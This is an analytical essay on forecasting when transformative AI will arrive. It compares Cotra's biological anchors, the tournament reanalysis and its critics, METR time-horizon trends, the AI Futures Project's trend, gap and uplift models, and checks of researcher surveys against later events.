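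The recalculation based the new requirement on how much AI research AI could automate, rather than on biology. It started from a guess that the best AI of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, then added Davidson's estimate of how much more effective compute it would take to go from slight to full automation. Nobody had measured the 2.5% well, and the plausible range ran from 1% to 10%. But it was at least an estimate of what existing systems could do, which the original anchors mostly lacked.

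### The same map with other people's pace

The Forecasting Research Institute ran an experiment that came close to separating the two quantities. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held from June to October 2022, 169 people answered dozens of forecasting questions, including some about computing. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar replaced the pace figures in Cotra's model with the superforecasters' median answers and kept Cotra's requirement unchanged.

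| Input or result | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Algorithms halve the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that TAI is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
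| Chance that TAI is affordable by 2100 | 78% | 60% |
| Median date | 2050 | About 2090 |

The median moved by forty years although the estimate of what remained to be done was the same. The superforecasters' most aggressive inputs gave a date of about 2065, and their most conservative gave one after 2100. Slower growth in spending made the biggest difference. Many of the superforecasters estimated the current cost of a large training run and multiplied it by a modest factor, while Cotra asked how much a company or government would pay for something so valuable.

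By 2023, the most expensive training run had already cost more than the superforecasters expected for 2024, and computation was cheaper than the lowest price in their forecast range. Cotra's price forecast was also too pessimistic, but by less.

They predicted algorithmic progress more accurately than Cotra had, although their questions covered only image recognition. The faster rate hardly improved their forecast date, probably because Cotra's model limits the total gain from algorithms to between one and five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor, so faster progress mostly means reaching the limit sooner. At threefold a year, the field gained nearly three orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2026, already more than the lowest of those limits.

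With the pace figures of the tournament's superforecasters, Cotra's model gives a 35% chance that TAI will be affordable by 2070. When the institute asked the superforecasters directly for the chance of TAI by 2070, their median answer was 3.75%. Pace can't explain the difference, because both forecasts reflect their views on pace. They must have thought that TAI needs much more computation than Cotra estimated, or that it also needs other things.

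Part of the gap comes from the definition. The direct question defined the arrival of TAI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, and someone could expect very capable AI without expecting such growth. But the superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, even though the survey defined AGI more loosely. They also inconsistently rated growth above 15% as slightly less likely by 2100 than by 2070.

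### Does the anchor measure anything?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021), who founded much of the field of AI safety, argues that the whole method is a mistake. He says the date of AGI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Available computing power follows a smooth graph, but knowledge is hard to quantify, and "we know almost nothing" about how much computing power each level of knowledge would require. He concludes that no one can forecast the date without knowing all three.

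Yudkowsky gives the example of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. They did so in 2008, but human-level AI did not appear because nobody knew how to build it on those machines. Yudkowsky also thinks that a builder who understood intelligence could make a mind with less computation than a brain uses. Computers can perform billions of sequential steps per second, while a neuron can perform at most a few hundred.

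In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered that most of this criticism is aimed at assumptions the report does not make. Cotra did not claim that developers would build TAI by imitating the brain or evolution, and she distinguished the date when the computation becomes affordable from an overall forecast. Epoch AI similarly describes the method as a soft upper bound. Training one giant model is an unusually brute-force approach, so if it would work by a certain date, a cheaper method might work sooner.

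This argument defends the report well as a bound, but less well as a median. Even if TAI will probably arrive by the time brute force becomes affordable, it is unclear how much earlier it might come. Cotra derived the median from the bound by judging that cheaper routes and unforeseen obstacles would cancel out, and the anchors provide no evidence for that judgement.

Looking back, Alexander thinks each side was partly right. Yudkowsky expected a new paradigm that would make the calculation irrelevant, but Alexander sees none so far. Developers improved AI mostly by scaling up, and effective compute has remained a usable measure. But Yudkowsky had also argued that TAI would come before 2050, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because it was slow enough that people invented something better. Alexander thinks deep learning is succeeding quickly.

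A 2026 rejoinder to Alexander argues that there was a shift. In 2024, developers began training models to reason at length before answering, which uses more computation each time the model runs. GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as its predecessor. If much of the recent progress came from a source missing from Cotra's model, the success of scaling up training is weaker evidence for her map than Alexander thinks. Alexander had noticed this change but considered it too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude. His defenders add that long reasoning soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, which limits how far it can replace bigger training runs.

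The rejoinder also objects to averaging. Alexander points out that the extreme anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would hardly change the result. The critic replies that if a method produces an estimate based on the nervous systems of worms, readers should doubt its other estimates too. Multiplying rough guesses works well when each is off by a factor of about two, because five independent errors of that size typically combine to a factor of less than five. It fails when one of the guesses has no connection to the thing being estimated.

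That criticism is fair for the evolution anchor, which hardly anyone took as a serious guide, but less so for the others. The speed of the brain and the data needs of neural networks are relevant to how much compute it takes to train a capable network. But the anchors lack a demonstrated link between those figures and TAI.

The engineer David Schneider-Joseph found a more specific weakness, which Alexander published in *Open Thread 422* (2026). Cotra drew on comparisons between human inventions and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines and kidneys or solar panels and leaves, to judge how much worse machine learning was than the brain. Most of those comparisons would have given similar results in 2000 or 2040, but the requirement was supposed to describe the algorithms of 2020.

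This matters because algorithms improve quickly. At threefold a year, they improve by a factor of about 3.5 billion in twenty years, and even at Cotra's slower rate they improve by nearly 200. An estimate that would be the same for 2000 and 2020 could be wrong by as much. Cotra did have some evidence tied to the date. She estimated that the models of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, and she thought this matched what people observed. But comparing a language model with a bee is subjective, and can hardly determine the requirement to within a few orders of magnitude.

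### One parameter, with no error bars

The blogger Nostalgebraist accepted more of the method but thought most of its detail was irrelevant. As Alexander describes his view, the model amounts to assuming that Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, will continue. If it does, developers will eventually have enough computation for any of the anchors, even for rerunning evolution. Nostalgebraist also said that Cotra's forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper and that she had spent her time on the wrong things.

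Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, and that given this one, the model is still useful for calculating a date. He concedes Nostalgebraist's point that one or two inputs determine the result. The important input turned out to be algorithms, which Nostalgebraist had mentioned almost in passing.

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (Hobbhahn, 2022), Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the safety group Apollo Research, objects that the model uses fixed rates for hardware prices and algorithmic progress when it should use distributions that change over time. The model is therefore too confident and does not show how much its forecast depends on these rates. A forecaster in 2020 who thought effective compute might grow anywhere from twofold to 10.7-fold a year would have expected to wait 11 to 38 years for the medium-horizon anchor, from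 uncertainty about pace alone. With growth fixed at 3.6-fold a year, the wait ranges only from 14 years for the short-horizon median to 27 years for the long-horizon median.

With wider error bars on the pace, the model would have given more weight to both the 2030s and the end of the century. Its median might still have been near 2050, but it would have shown, before anyone knew the answer, that a few weeks of research on algorithms would be more useful than further work on the genome.

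Hobbhahn also rebuilt the model with his own estimates and got a median of 2036. He cut the halving time for algorithms to between 1.3 and 1.6 years and assumed slightly slower hardware progress. He also lowered the estimated training requirement. He thought a transformative model could run on about a third of the brain's computation, where Cotra had assumed ten times the brain's. Because a smaller network also needs less data, this change lowers the requirement nearly a thousandfold. He also moved weight from the evolution and genome anchors to the lifetime and short-horizon ones.

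In 2022, Cotra moved her own forecast to 2040, mostly because she had thought and talked about the subject more, not because of new events. A commenter on Alexander's retrospective suspects that social pressure helped produce her original date. The commenter suggests that if Cotra had known the true rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the answer again sounded reasonable. Alexander doubts this because Cotra used the only suitable study that existed. The suspicion can't be tested, but Hobbhahn's version and the tournament's show that a model with this many adjustable inputs can produce any date from the 2030s to the next century without looking absurd.

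### Whether anyone has tested the requirement

Alexander thinks the anchors have held up because they match both how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it still seems to have to go. The comparison with past progress is a fair observation about scaling, but the comparison with the remaining work relies on his impression of what the anchors were supposed to estimate.

So far, events have tested only the bottom of the range. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, it reached between 10²⁹ and 10³⁰ FLOP in 2020 terms by the end of 2026. That is above the median of the lifetime anchor but below the medians of all the others. The economy has not changed on the scale of the industrial revolution, so the lifetime anchor now looks less likely. But Cotra gave it a weight of only 5%, and removing it would raise the probability reserved for none of the anchors being right from 10% to just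 10.5%. Six years of record-breaking growth have therefore revealed little about the requirement.

Alexander also considers the short-horizon anchor refuted, because AI can now do tasks that take people hours and still isn't transformative. This seems to confuse two kinds of horizon. METR's time horizons describe the tasks that a finished system can do, while Cotra's describe how long its trainers have to wait for feedback. She explicitly allowed that a model trained on quick feedback might learn to do long tasks. If such a model became transformative, it would support the short-horizon anchor.

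The corrected model's date near 2030 does not confirm the map either. Alexander compares that date with current forecasts, which could share the same errors. The AI Futures Project's forecasters, for example, drew on Cotra's framework before developing their own, so their agreement with a corrected version of it is not fully independent.

Even the arrival of TAI would not by itself show how fast effective compute had grown or how much TAI had required. Suppose TAI arrives in 2030. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since 2020, the requirement was about 2 × 10³³ FLOP, near the genome anchor. If it has grown fivefold a year, because Epoch AI's measure of algorithmic progress doesn't carry over to the skills that matter for TAI, the requirement was about 10³⁰ FLOP, a tenth of the short-horizon median. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to know how much computation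 the finished system would have needed with 2020 algorithms, and nobody is going to train it that way to find out.

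## Models that extend trends and list gaps

Cotra had to infer the requirement for TAI from brains and evolution, and nobody can test that inference before TAI exists. By 2025, AI systems could do enough real programming for forecasters to start from their performance instead. Forecasters built two kinds of model. A trend model projects how the difficulty of the tasks AI can complete will grow, and estimates when it will reach a level that ought to be enough for the milestone. A gap model lists the abilities that those tasks don't test and estimates how long AI will take to achieve each one.

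### How METR measures a time horizon

Both kinds of model use the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025 (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan et al., 2025). METR pays skilled people to attempt software, machine-learning and security tasks, and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then tries every task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best public models at the time, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

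The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents usually finish several times faster than people. The human times are also those of a newcomer. On problems in METR's own software, hired testers took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code.

Ziegler and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in 2024. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger collection of tasks:

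| Models released | Doubling time, 2025 tasks | Doubling time, 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

In November 2026, MIT Technology Review still quoted a doubling time of four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That matches the trend since 2023.

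Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, although the AI models were mostly the same. Even so, METR's data give a more precise estimate of the pace than of the present level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the trend line without changing its slope. Such an error still matters to a forecast, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress.

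Some doublings may also take more work than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long 228 tasks take humans with how difficult the same tasks were for 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

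GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, was near the start of the easy stretch, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was past its end. If the underlying pace had stayed the same, the doublings should have slowed after that. But between February and November 2025, the best horizon on METR's newer tasks rose from 60 to 320 minutes, a doubling every 3.7 months. So the underlying pace probably increased, and the change doesn't show in the straight trend line. The evidence is thin, since METR's interval for the 320-minute estimate runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

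METR is also running out of hard tasks. Its January 2026 collection had only 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and people had been timed on just five of them. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. From May, METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks.

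### Extending the trend to a superhuman coder

The AI Futures Project published a trend model and a gap model with its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes both models, to which forecasters from the company FutureSearch also contributed. Both models forecast when AI will reach a milestone called the superhuman coder. This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of it as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power.

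The trend model starts from the 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025. Lifland's median for the required horizon was 10 years, and both forecasters' median for the doubling time was 4.5 months. With constant doubling and 2,000 hours in a work-year, the calculation is short:

1. Ten work-years are 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times the starting horizon.
2. It takes 16.3 doublings to multiply something by 80,000.
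3. At 4.5 months each, they take about 73 months, which ends in spring 2031.

Lifland's 80% interval for the required horizon runs from one month to 1,200 years, a factor of 14,400. If the doubling time stays at 4.5 months, the wait across that interval ranges only from 42 to 104 months. The interval for the doubling time, 2.5 to 9 months, spans a factor of only 3.6, but across it the wait ranges from 41 to 147 months. The pace therefore contributes more uncertainty here than the remaining work does, unlike in the earlier example of the waiting-time formula.

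As with the biological anchors, exponential growth turns a huge range of thresholds into a much smaller range of waiting times. Jurkovic's required horizon was about 1.5 months, roughly an eightieth of Lifland's, but it shortens the wait only to 45 months.

Lifland's ten-year threshold already includes an allowance for work that METR's tasks leave out. He thought an AI that could do real six-month projects would probably be good enough. He raised this to ten years on METR's scale partly because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which real projects often lack. If the doubling time stays constant, the increase adds 19 months to the forecast.

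This treats the missing work as a longer task of the same kind, which is justified only if some finite horizon is enough. Suppose a forecaster accepts Lifland's interval but adds a 20% chance that no horizon on METR's tasks would be enough, because the job requires something the tasks never test. With the pace fixed, the median wait increases only from 73 months to about 81. But the forecaster can no longer give a date by which success is 90% likely, so the 80% interval has no upper end.

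The required horizon also means little unless the forecaster specifies the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It predicted a horizon of only hours or days at 90% reliability. An AI could therefore exceed a ten-year horizon on such tasks and still be far from replacing the engineers.

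### Growth that outruns every threshold

Constant doubling was only one of the possibilities in the trend model. Lifland gave it 45%, gave another 45% to doublings that each take 10% less time than the last, and gave 10% to doublings that each take 10% more. He thought that going from one-month to two-month tasks might require fewer new skills than going from one day to two. With the other inputs at their medians, these are the waits in months:

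| Growth | Required horizon 1 month | 10 years | 1,200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% quicker | 28 | 37 | 41 |
| Constant doubling | 42 | 73 | 104 |
| Each doubling 10% slower | 65 | 168 | 365 |

In the top row, the amount of remaining work has almost no effect on the forecast date. The doubling times form a geometric series that adds up to 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028 and every threshold is reached by then. In the bottom row, the same range of thresholds gives dates spread over 25 years.

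A computational physicist who worked through the code in 2025 raised a central objection that the accelerating curve reaches infinity on the same date even if AI starts with a horizon of a nanosecond. Another reader changed the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which adds about 36 doublings. The most likely arrival year was still 2026, and the median was 2035.

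Lifland replied that anyone who starts from a much shorter horizon should also give acceleration a lower probability, because his reasons for expecting acceleration apply mainly to long tasks. That is a fair answer about horizons of nanoseconds, but it isn't evidence for the 10% figure. The physicist also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's eleven data points, and they matched the past about equally well. By 2030, one curve's horizon was infinite, while the other's was still a few months.

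### Seven gaps

Lifland trusted the gap model more because it treats the missing abilities separately instead of representing them all by a longer task. The model starts when AI masters RE-Bench, a set of AI research-engineering problems on which METR has timed people for up to eight hours. The forecasters then list seven gaps between that point and a superhuman coder. Each gap is a harder version of the previous one, so AI has to close them in order.

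They measure the gaps in months of progress at the 2024 pace, which separates the amount of remaining work from the pace of research. The table gives their medians, with 80% intervals for Lifland.

| Gap | What AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Change code in files totalling over 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 | 11 |
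| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several connected projects | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | Do the exact projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Do all this with many more, much faster agents | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Unknown unknowns | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 | 14.7 |
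| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The simulation then converts these months into calendar time. In 2024, better algorithms and more computing power each accounted for half of progress. Lifland's estimates imply that when AI masters RE-Bench, it makes algorithmic progress about 17% faster than in 2024, and when it becomes a superhuman coder, 8.5 times as fast. The speed-up grows exponentially with the share of the total gap that AI has crossed. If computing power keeps growing at its 2024 rate, 42.5 months of work take about 22 calendar months.

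In the gap model, Lifland's median was December 2028, Jurkovic's was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032. FutureSearch (2025) later described its predicted wait as about three times as long as the other forecasters'. It thought that closing the gap in feedback loops would take three times as much progress as Lifland estimated and six times as much as Jurkovic estimated. FutureSearch doubted that AI would learn to plan well without cheap, automatic scoring, and noted that the agents on RE-Bench had asked for their score about ten times as often as the human experts had.

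### How big should the last row be?

The last row is an explicit allowance for unlisted work, which few forecasts include. It makes up about 13% of Lifland's total, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's. These percentages are rough because every row has a long upper tail, which usually makes the median of the total higher than the sum of the medians. For example, Lifland's last row has a median of 5.5 months but a mean of about 13.

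Lifland and Jurkovic give no reasons for their figures in this row. FutureSearch repeats word for word what it wrote about feedback loops, so its estimate of 14.7 months seems to cover a difficulty already on the list.

RAND's records of pioneer process plants offer a rough comparison for Lifland's allowance of 5.5 months for unlisted gaps. Cost estimates for those plants covered 78% of the final cost when made at the end of project definition, and 49% when made during research and development. If Lifland's six named gaps, which add up to 37 months, covered the same shares of the work, the missing part would be about 10 months or about 39 months, respectively. Neither number can replace 5.5, because RAND's shortfalls also include listed items that cost more than expected, and chemical plants aren't software. But Lifland's allowance would suit a project whose engineers had already settled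 the design.

The row also has little effect on the date. When AI speeds up research as Lifland expects, 5.5 months of work add less than three months to the wait. An extra 39 months of work would add about 20 months. The model allows for some bad luck by drawing the gap sizes with a positive correlation, so a simulation with large listed gaps will usually have a large unknown gap as well.

### New gaps and old guesses

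Some critics doubted that anyone could write such a list. One reader argued that people are bad at judging which abilities a job needs, so new gaps appear once AI has closed the old ones. The reader also noted that the list left out the ability to generate new ideas. A scenario author replied that a superhuman coder doesn't need that ability much, since the milestone covers carrying out experiments rather than choosing them. The author also thought earlier tests had been more clearly far from the goal, but accepted chess as a cautionary example.

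The reply about new ideas works for this milestone, though not for an AI that has to do the research itself. The more general objection, about how the list changes, is harder to answer. Suppose AI closes gaps representing 12 months of work each year, while forecasters discover new gaps that add 6 months. The list then shrinks at half the expected speed, and 37 months of work take more than six years. A single allowance set in advance covers this only if the forecaster correctly guesses how much work future discoveries will add in total. Publishing a new list every year would show how fast gaps appear, but the AI Futures Project replaced the gap model within the year.

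The physicist objected instead that the gaps are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet, and that nobody can check them against data. The starting point, the date when AI would master RE-Bench, was also partly a guess. The forecasters had fitted a curve to past scores that put mastery in 2026, but the simulation used their own intervals instead, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The curve also assumed that scores would level off well above the best human result. When the physicist estimated the ceiling from the data, the fit implied that scores had nearly stopped rising.

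The model also conflicted with its authors' beliefs about the past. When run backwards, Jurkovic's version implied that AI research was about 66% faster in early 2025 than in 2022, but he had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

The authors paid the physicist a $500 reward for finding mistakes and agreed to correct several parts of the write-up. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. The physicist preferred a simpler model or none. The authors asked what people should use instead, and thought a forecast should include a best guess for each factor that matters. Leaving out a row for feedback loops does amount to assuming the gap is zero. But a detailed model can look better supported than it is, and most of the detail in this one came from judgement.

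Lifland had meanwhile revised both models. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the trend model, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the gap model. The biggest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which added 13 months to the trend model and 8 to the gap model. The other changes concerned how horizons grow and how fast labour, computing power and software improve. None of the changes altered the list of gaps or the size of any non-horizon gap, so the criticism left the account of the remaining work almost unchanged.

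### From time horizons to coding uplift

In December 2025 the forecasters replaced both models with the AI Futures Model, which predicts when the Automated Coder will arrive. It simulates the growth of effective compute and, in its original form, used a required time horizon to estimate how much effective compute the milestone needs. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes Kwa's model of research automation as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models.

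In April 2026, the AI Futures Project changed its estimates of both pace and remaining work. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because newly tested AI models had continued the fast trend. He also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the 80% horizon was then one hour and the doubling time stays constant, the faster pace shortens the wait from 69 months to 50. The lower requirement shortens it further to 44, so the faster pace accounts for about three quarters of the total reduction.

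Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagreed about the required horizon. Kokotajlo argues that an Automated Coder can arrive before it is able to do the longest projects, as long as it improves fast enough that its horizon stays ahead of the tasks it needs to do. Lifland told a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog that he didn't fully understand this argument. He guessed that the biggest difference outside the model was that Kokotajlo intuitively feels coding agents are on track to reach the milestone in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels progress is slower.

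In August 2026 the group made coding uplift its preferred measure because that measure's end point is much less uncertain. In the three-parameter version described earlier, the speed-up rises from twofold to twentyfold, and the gain over working without AI doubles every five months.

Uplift has another advantage for handling unlisted work. METR's tasks include only what their designers put in them, but uplift reflects everything that slows engineers at an AI company, including obstacles nobody has named. Halstead argues that AI systems' unreliable judgement and poor alignment have already held uplift back, so the trend should already account for them.

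He adds that the trend could slow if those problems improve less quickly than technical skill. If AI does its share of a job instantly, a twofold speed-up leaves people with half of the original work, and a twentyfold speed-up leaves them with 5%. So if AI can't help with a neglected part of the job that takes 10% of engineers' time, the speed-up can never exceed tenfold. Uplift could grow for years before the limit became apparent. The full model avoids a permanent limit by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, which the forecasters think is more realistic. This version therefore also assumes that a finite amount of progress is enough.

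The new measure also makes the two quantities less separate. In the time-horizon version, the forecasters choose the horizon that the milestone requires. In the preferred version, they enter today's uplift and its growth rate, and the full model calculates the capability level at which AI can do all the coding. An error in the measured growth rate can therefore affect both the predicted pace and the predicted requirement.

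The growth rate is also hard to measure. According to the AI Futures Project, the rise from 1.25 to 4 in surveys of Anthropic's staff implies a doubling time of about two months. The first figure was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent, and the second was a geometric mean from a later survey, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Correcting for an unusually strong new AI model raised the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who felt that growth was slower. In the three-parameter version, these three doubling times give waits of about 8, 15 and 21 months.

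The group also tried company revenue, which had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests. Customers presumably stop paying for tools that fail in practice, so revenue should reflect some obstacles that tests miss. But revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sells. The forecasters gave uplift the most weight.

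### Adjustments by hand

The AI Futures Model does not account for unknown unknowns, so each forecaster decides how much to adjust for them. In August 2026 Kokotajlo made no adjustment for them. He knew of no argument strong enough to move him far from the model's result, but he shifted the date one month earlier to reflect how fast events were following *AI 2027*.

Lifland lengthened his forecast to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and, by a little, for shortages of training data. Most of his allowance for what he had missed was outside the 2025 gap model. The model's row for unknown unknowns added less than three months to the wait, while he added at least a year by hand when he moved his forecast from December 2028 to 2030.

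Halstead lowered the chance of an Automated Coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. His correction matters more for the later date, where it almost doubles the probability of a longer wait. Some of his other reasons pointed towards earlier dates, so the allowance for unknowns alone may be larger than these cuts. He also thought that AI research might contain sequential steps that the model leaves out, so in a randomly chosen quarter of the simulations he set a minimum of six months for going from the Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts.

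An adjustment of this kind can cover mistakes in the structure of the model, which an extra row can't. But readers who see how far a forecaster moved the date can't tell how much of the change was for missing work. Separate figures for data shortages, modelling mistakes and unlisted abilities would let readers check each one later.

### Faster scores and missing judgement

By November 2026, new evidence about research pace had made the August forecasts outdated. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

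They relied on METR's study of Anthropic. According to the Chinese report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), Anthropic's models had gained about 29 points a year on an internal index since October 2025, up from about 15. METR's central estimate was that the pace had increased 1.9-fold, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. Most of the tests had clear goals and checkable results.

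A gain on such tests is strong evidence that AI is closing the listed gaps faster, but weaker evidence about work without clear goals, which METR examined later that month. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's evaluations. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that AI did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI designed useful, and AI was worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

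These failures matter more for a Superhuman AI Researcher than for a superhuman coder, which could leave the design of an evaluation to somebody else. They also resemble the feedback-loops gap from 2025, so forecasters had already listed at least part of this work. Lifland wrote that year that progress on easily checked tasks kept surprising him, while its practical effects fell short of what he expected. He gave the gap a median of six months, with an upper end of 45 months. If judgement turns out to be what holds AI back, the forecasters will have underestimated a gap they had listed, and a larger allowance for unknown unknowns would have corrected the date only by accident.

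## Predictions checked against events

A forecast date can turn out right because the forecaster's mistakes about the pace of research and the amount remaining cancelled out. A wrong date doesn't show which of the two the forecaster misjudged. Several predictions from the same person or survey are more informative, because a mistake about the pace affects all of them, while each milestone has its own remaining research.

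### A test with many milestones

For each milestone, divide the actual wait by the predicted wait. Since a wait is remaining work divided by pace, the result is the product of two factors:

actual wait ÷ predicted wait = (actual work ÷ predicted work) × (predicted pace ÷ actual pace)

If all the milestones share one pace, an error in the predicted pace scales every predicted wait by the same factor. Suppose a forecaster estimates the remaining research correctly but expects it to go half as fast as it does. Predicted waits of 2, 6 and 20 years then become 1, 3 and 10. Errors in estimating the remaining research differ between milestones, so some arrive far earlier than predicted and others far later. These errors can also change the order in which milestones arrive, which a shared pace error can't do.

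This test may not distinguish errors about pace from errors about remaining work. If a forecaster thinks every milestone needs twice as much work as it does, the ratios look exactly like those from a pace error. Abilities can also progress at different rates, so a wide spread may come from misjudging how fast each ability was improving rather than how far it had to go.

The milestones are a biased sample. People who want to score their predictions later choose tasks with clear results, which are also the tasks AI developers can train for most easily. A list of such tasks will tend to make AI look closer to AGI than it is, and it leaves out work that nobody has thought of.

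An overall accuracy score can't show whether forecasters misjudged the pace of research or the amount remaining. *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's 2023 article in the magazine *Asterisk*, cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat Laplace's rule of succession by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on those about AI. The smaller margin may mean that AI is harder to forecast than other subjects, or that the site asks harder questions about it, but neither number shows what the forecasters got wrong.

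### What AI researchers expected in 2016 and 2022

Besides HLMI and FAOL, Grace's surveys asked researchers about 32 narrower milestones. Alexander compared the 2016 medians with events up to 2023 and found that six milestones had come early and six were late. On average, then, the respondents judged progress well. The spread looks worse, especially with two outcomes from after 2023. These are six of the 32 milestones:

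| Milestone | Expected wait from 2016 | Actual wait | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 50 years | 10 years | 0.2 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 10 years | 5 years | 0.5 |
| Transcribe speech in many accents as well as a person | 10 years | 6 years | 0.6 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 7 years | 7 years | 1.0 |
| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert | 5 years | 6 years | 1.2 |
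| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 5.5 years | Over 10 years | Over 1.8 |

The first row uses 2026 as its date because AI began to settle well-known open problems that year. A recent status report for the last row comes from *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a November discussion in which Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, listed folding laundry at roughly human speed among the things he expected robots to do in 2027.

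The highest and lowest ratios differ by at least a factor of nine. Assuming that the whole field moves five times faster would correct the date for theorems but make the date for laundry much less accurate. So the respondents must have misjudged the relative sizes of the two problems, or how fast the field would advance on each. An error about speed is quite plausible, since a computer can check millions of practice proofs overnight but can't check attempts at laundry that quickly.

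When Alexander checked the 2022 survey's 32 milestones a year later, nine had arrived earlier than expected and none had arrived late. Every median date was 2024 or later, so a check that early could not have found any late arrivals.

Even so, the respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. A well-calibrated group should expect about three such surprises among 32 milestones.

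Misjudging the pace of research can't explain some of those errors. AI had already won at professional-level poker in 2019, yet the 2022 respondents expected this to take until 2027. No research remained to be done, so no correction to the pace would have produced the right answer. Respondents also expected five other milestones to take four to ten years, but ChatGPT met them three months after the survey closed. For pace alone to explain those errors, research would have had to go 16 to 40 times faster than the respondents thought.

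The order in which the milestones were reached also suggests that a shared error about pace doesn't fully explain the forecast errors. A shared error would have left the order intact, but the correlation between the respondents' expected dates and the actual dates was only 0.1 to 0.2. The task they expected first, beating the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, had still not been achieved in 2023. However, half of the 32 medians were exactly 2027, so the respondents had barely ranked the tasks.

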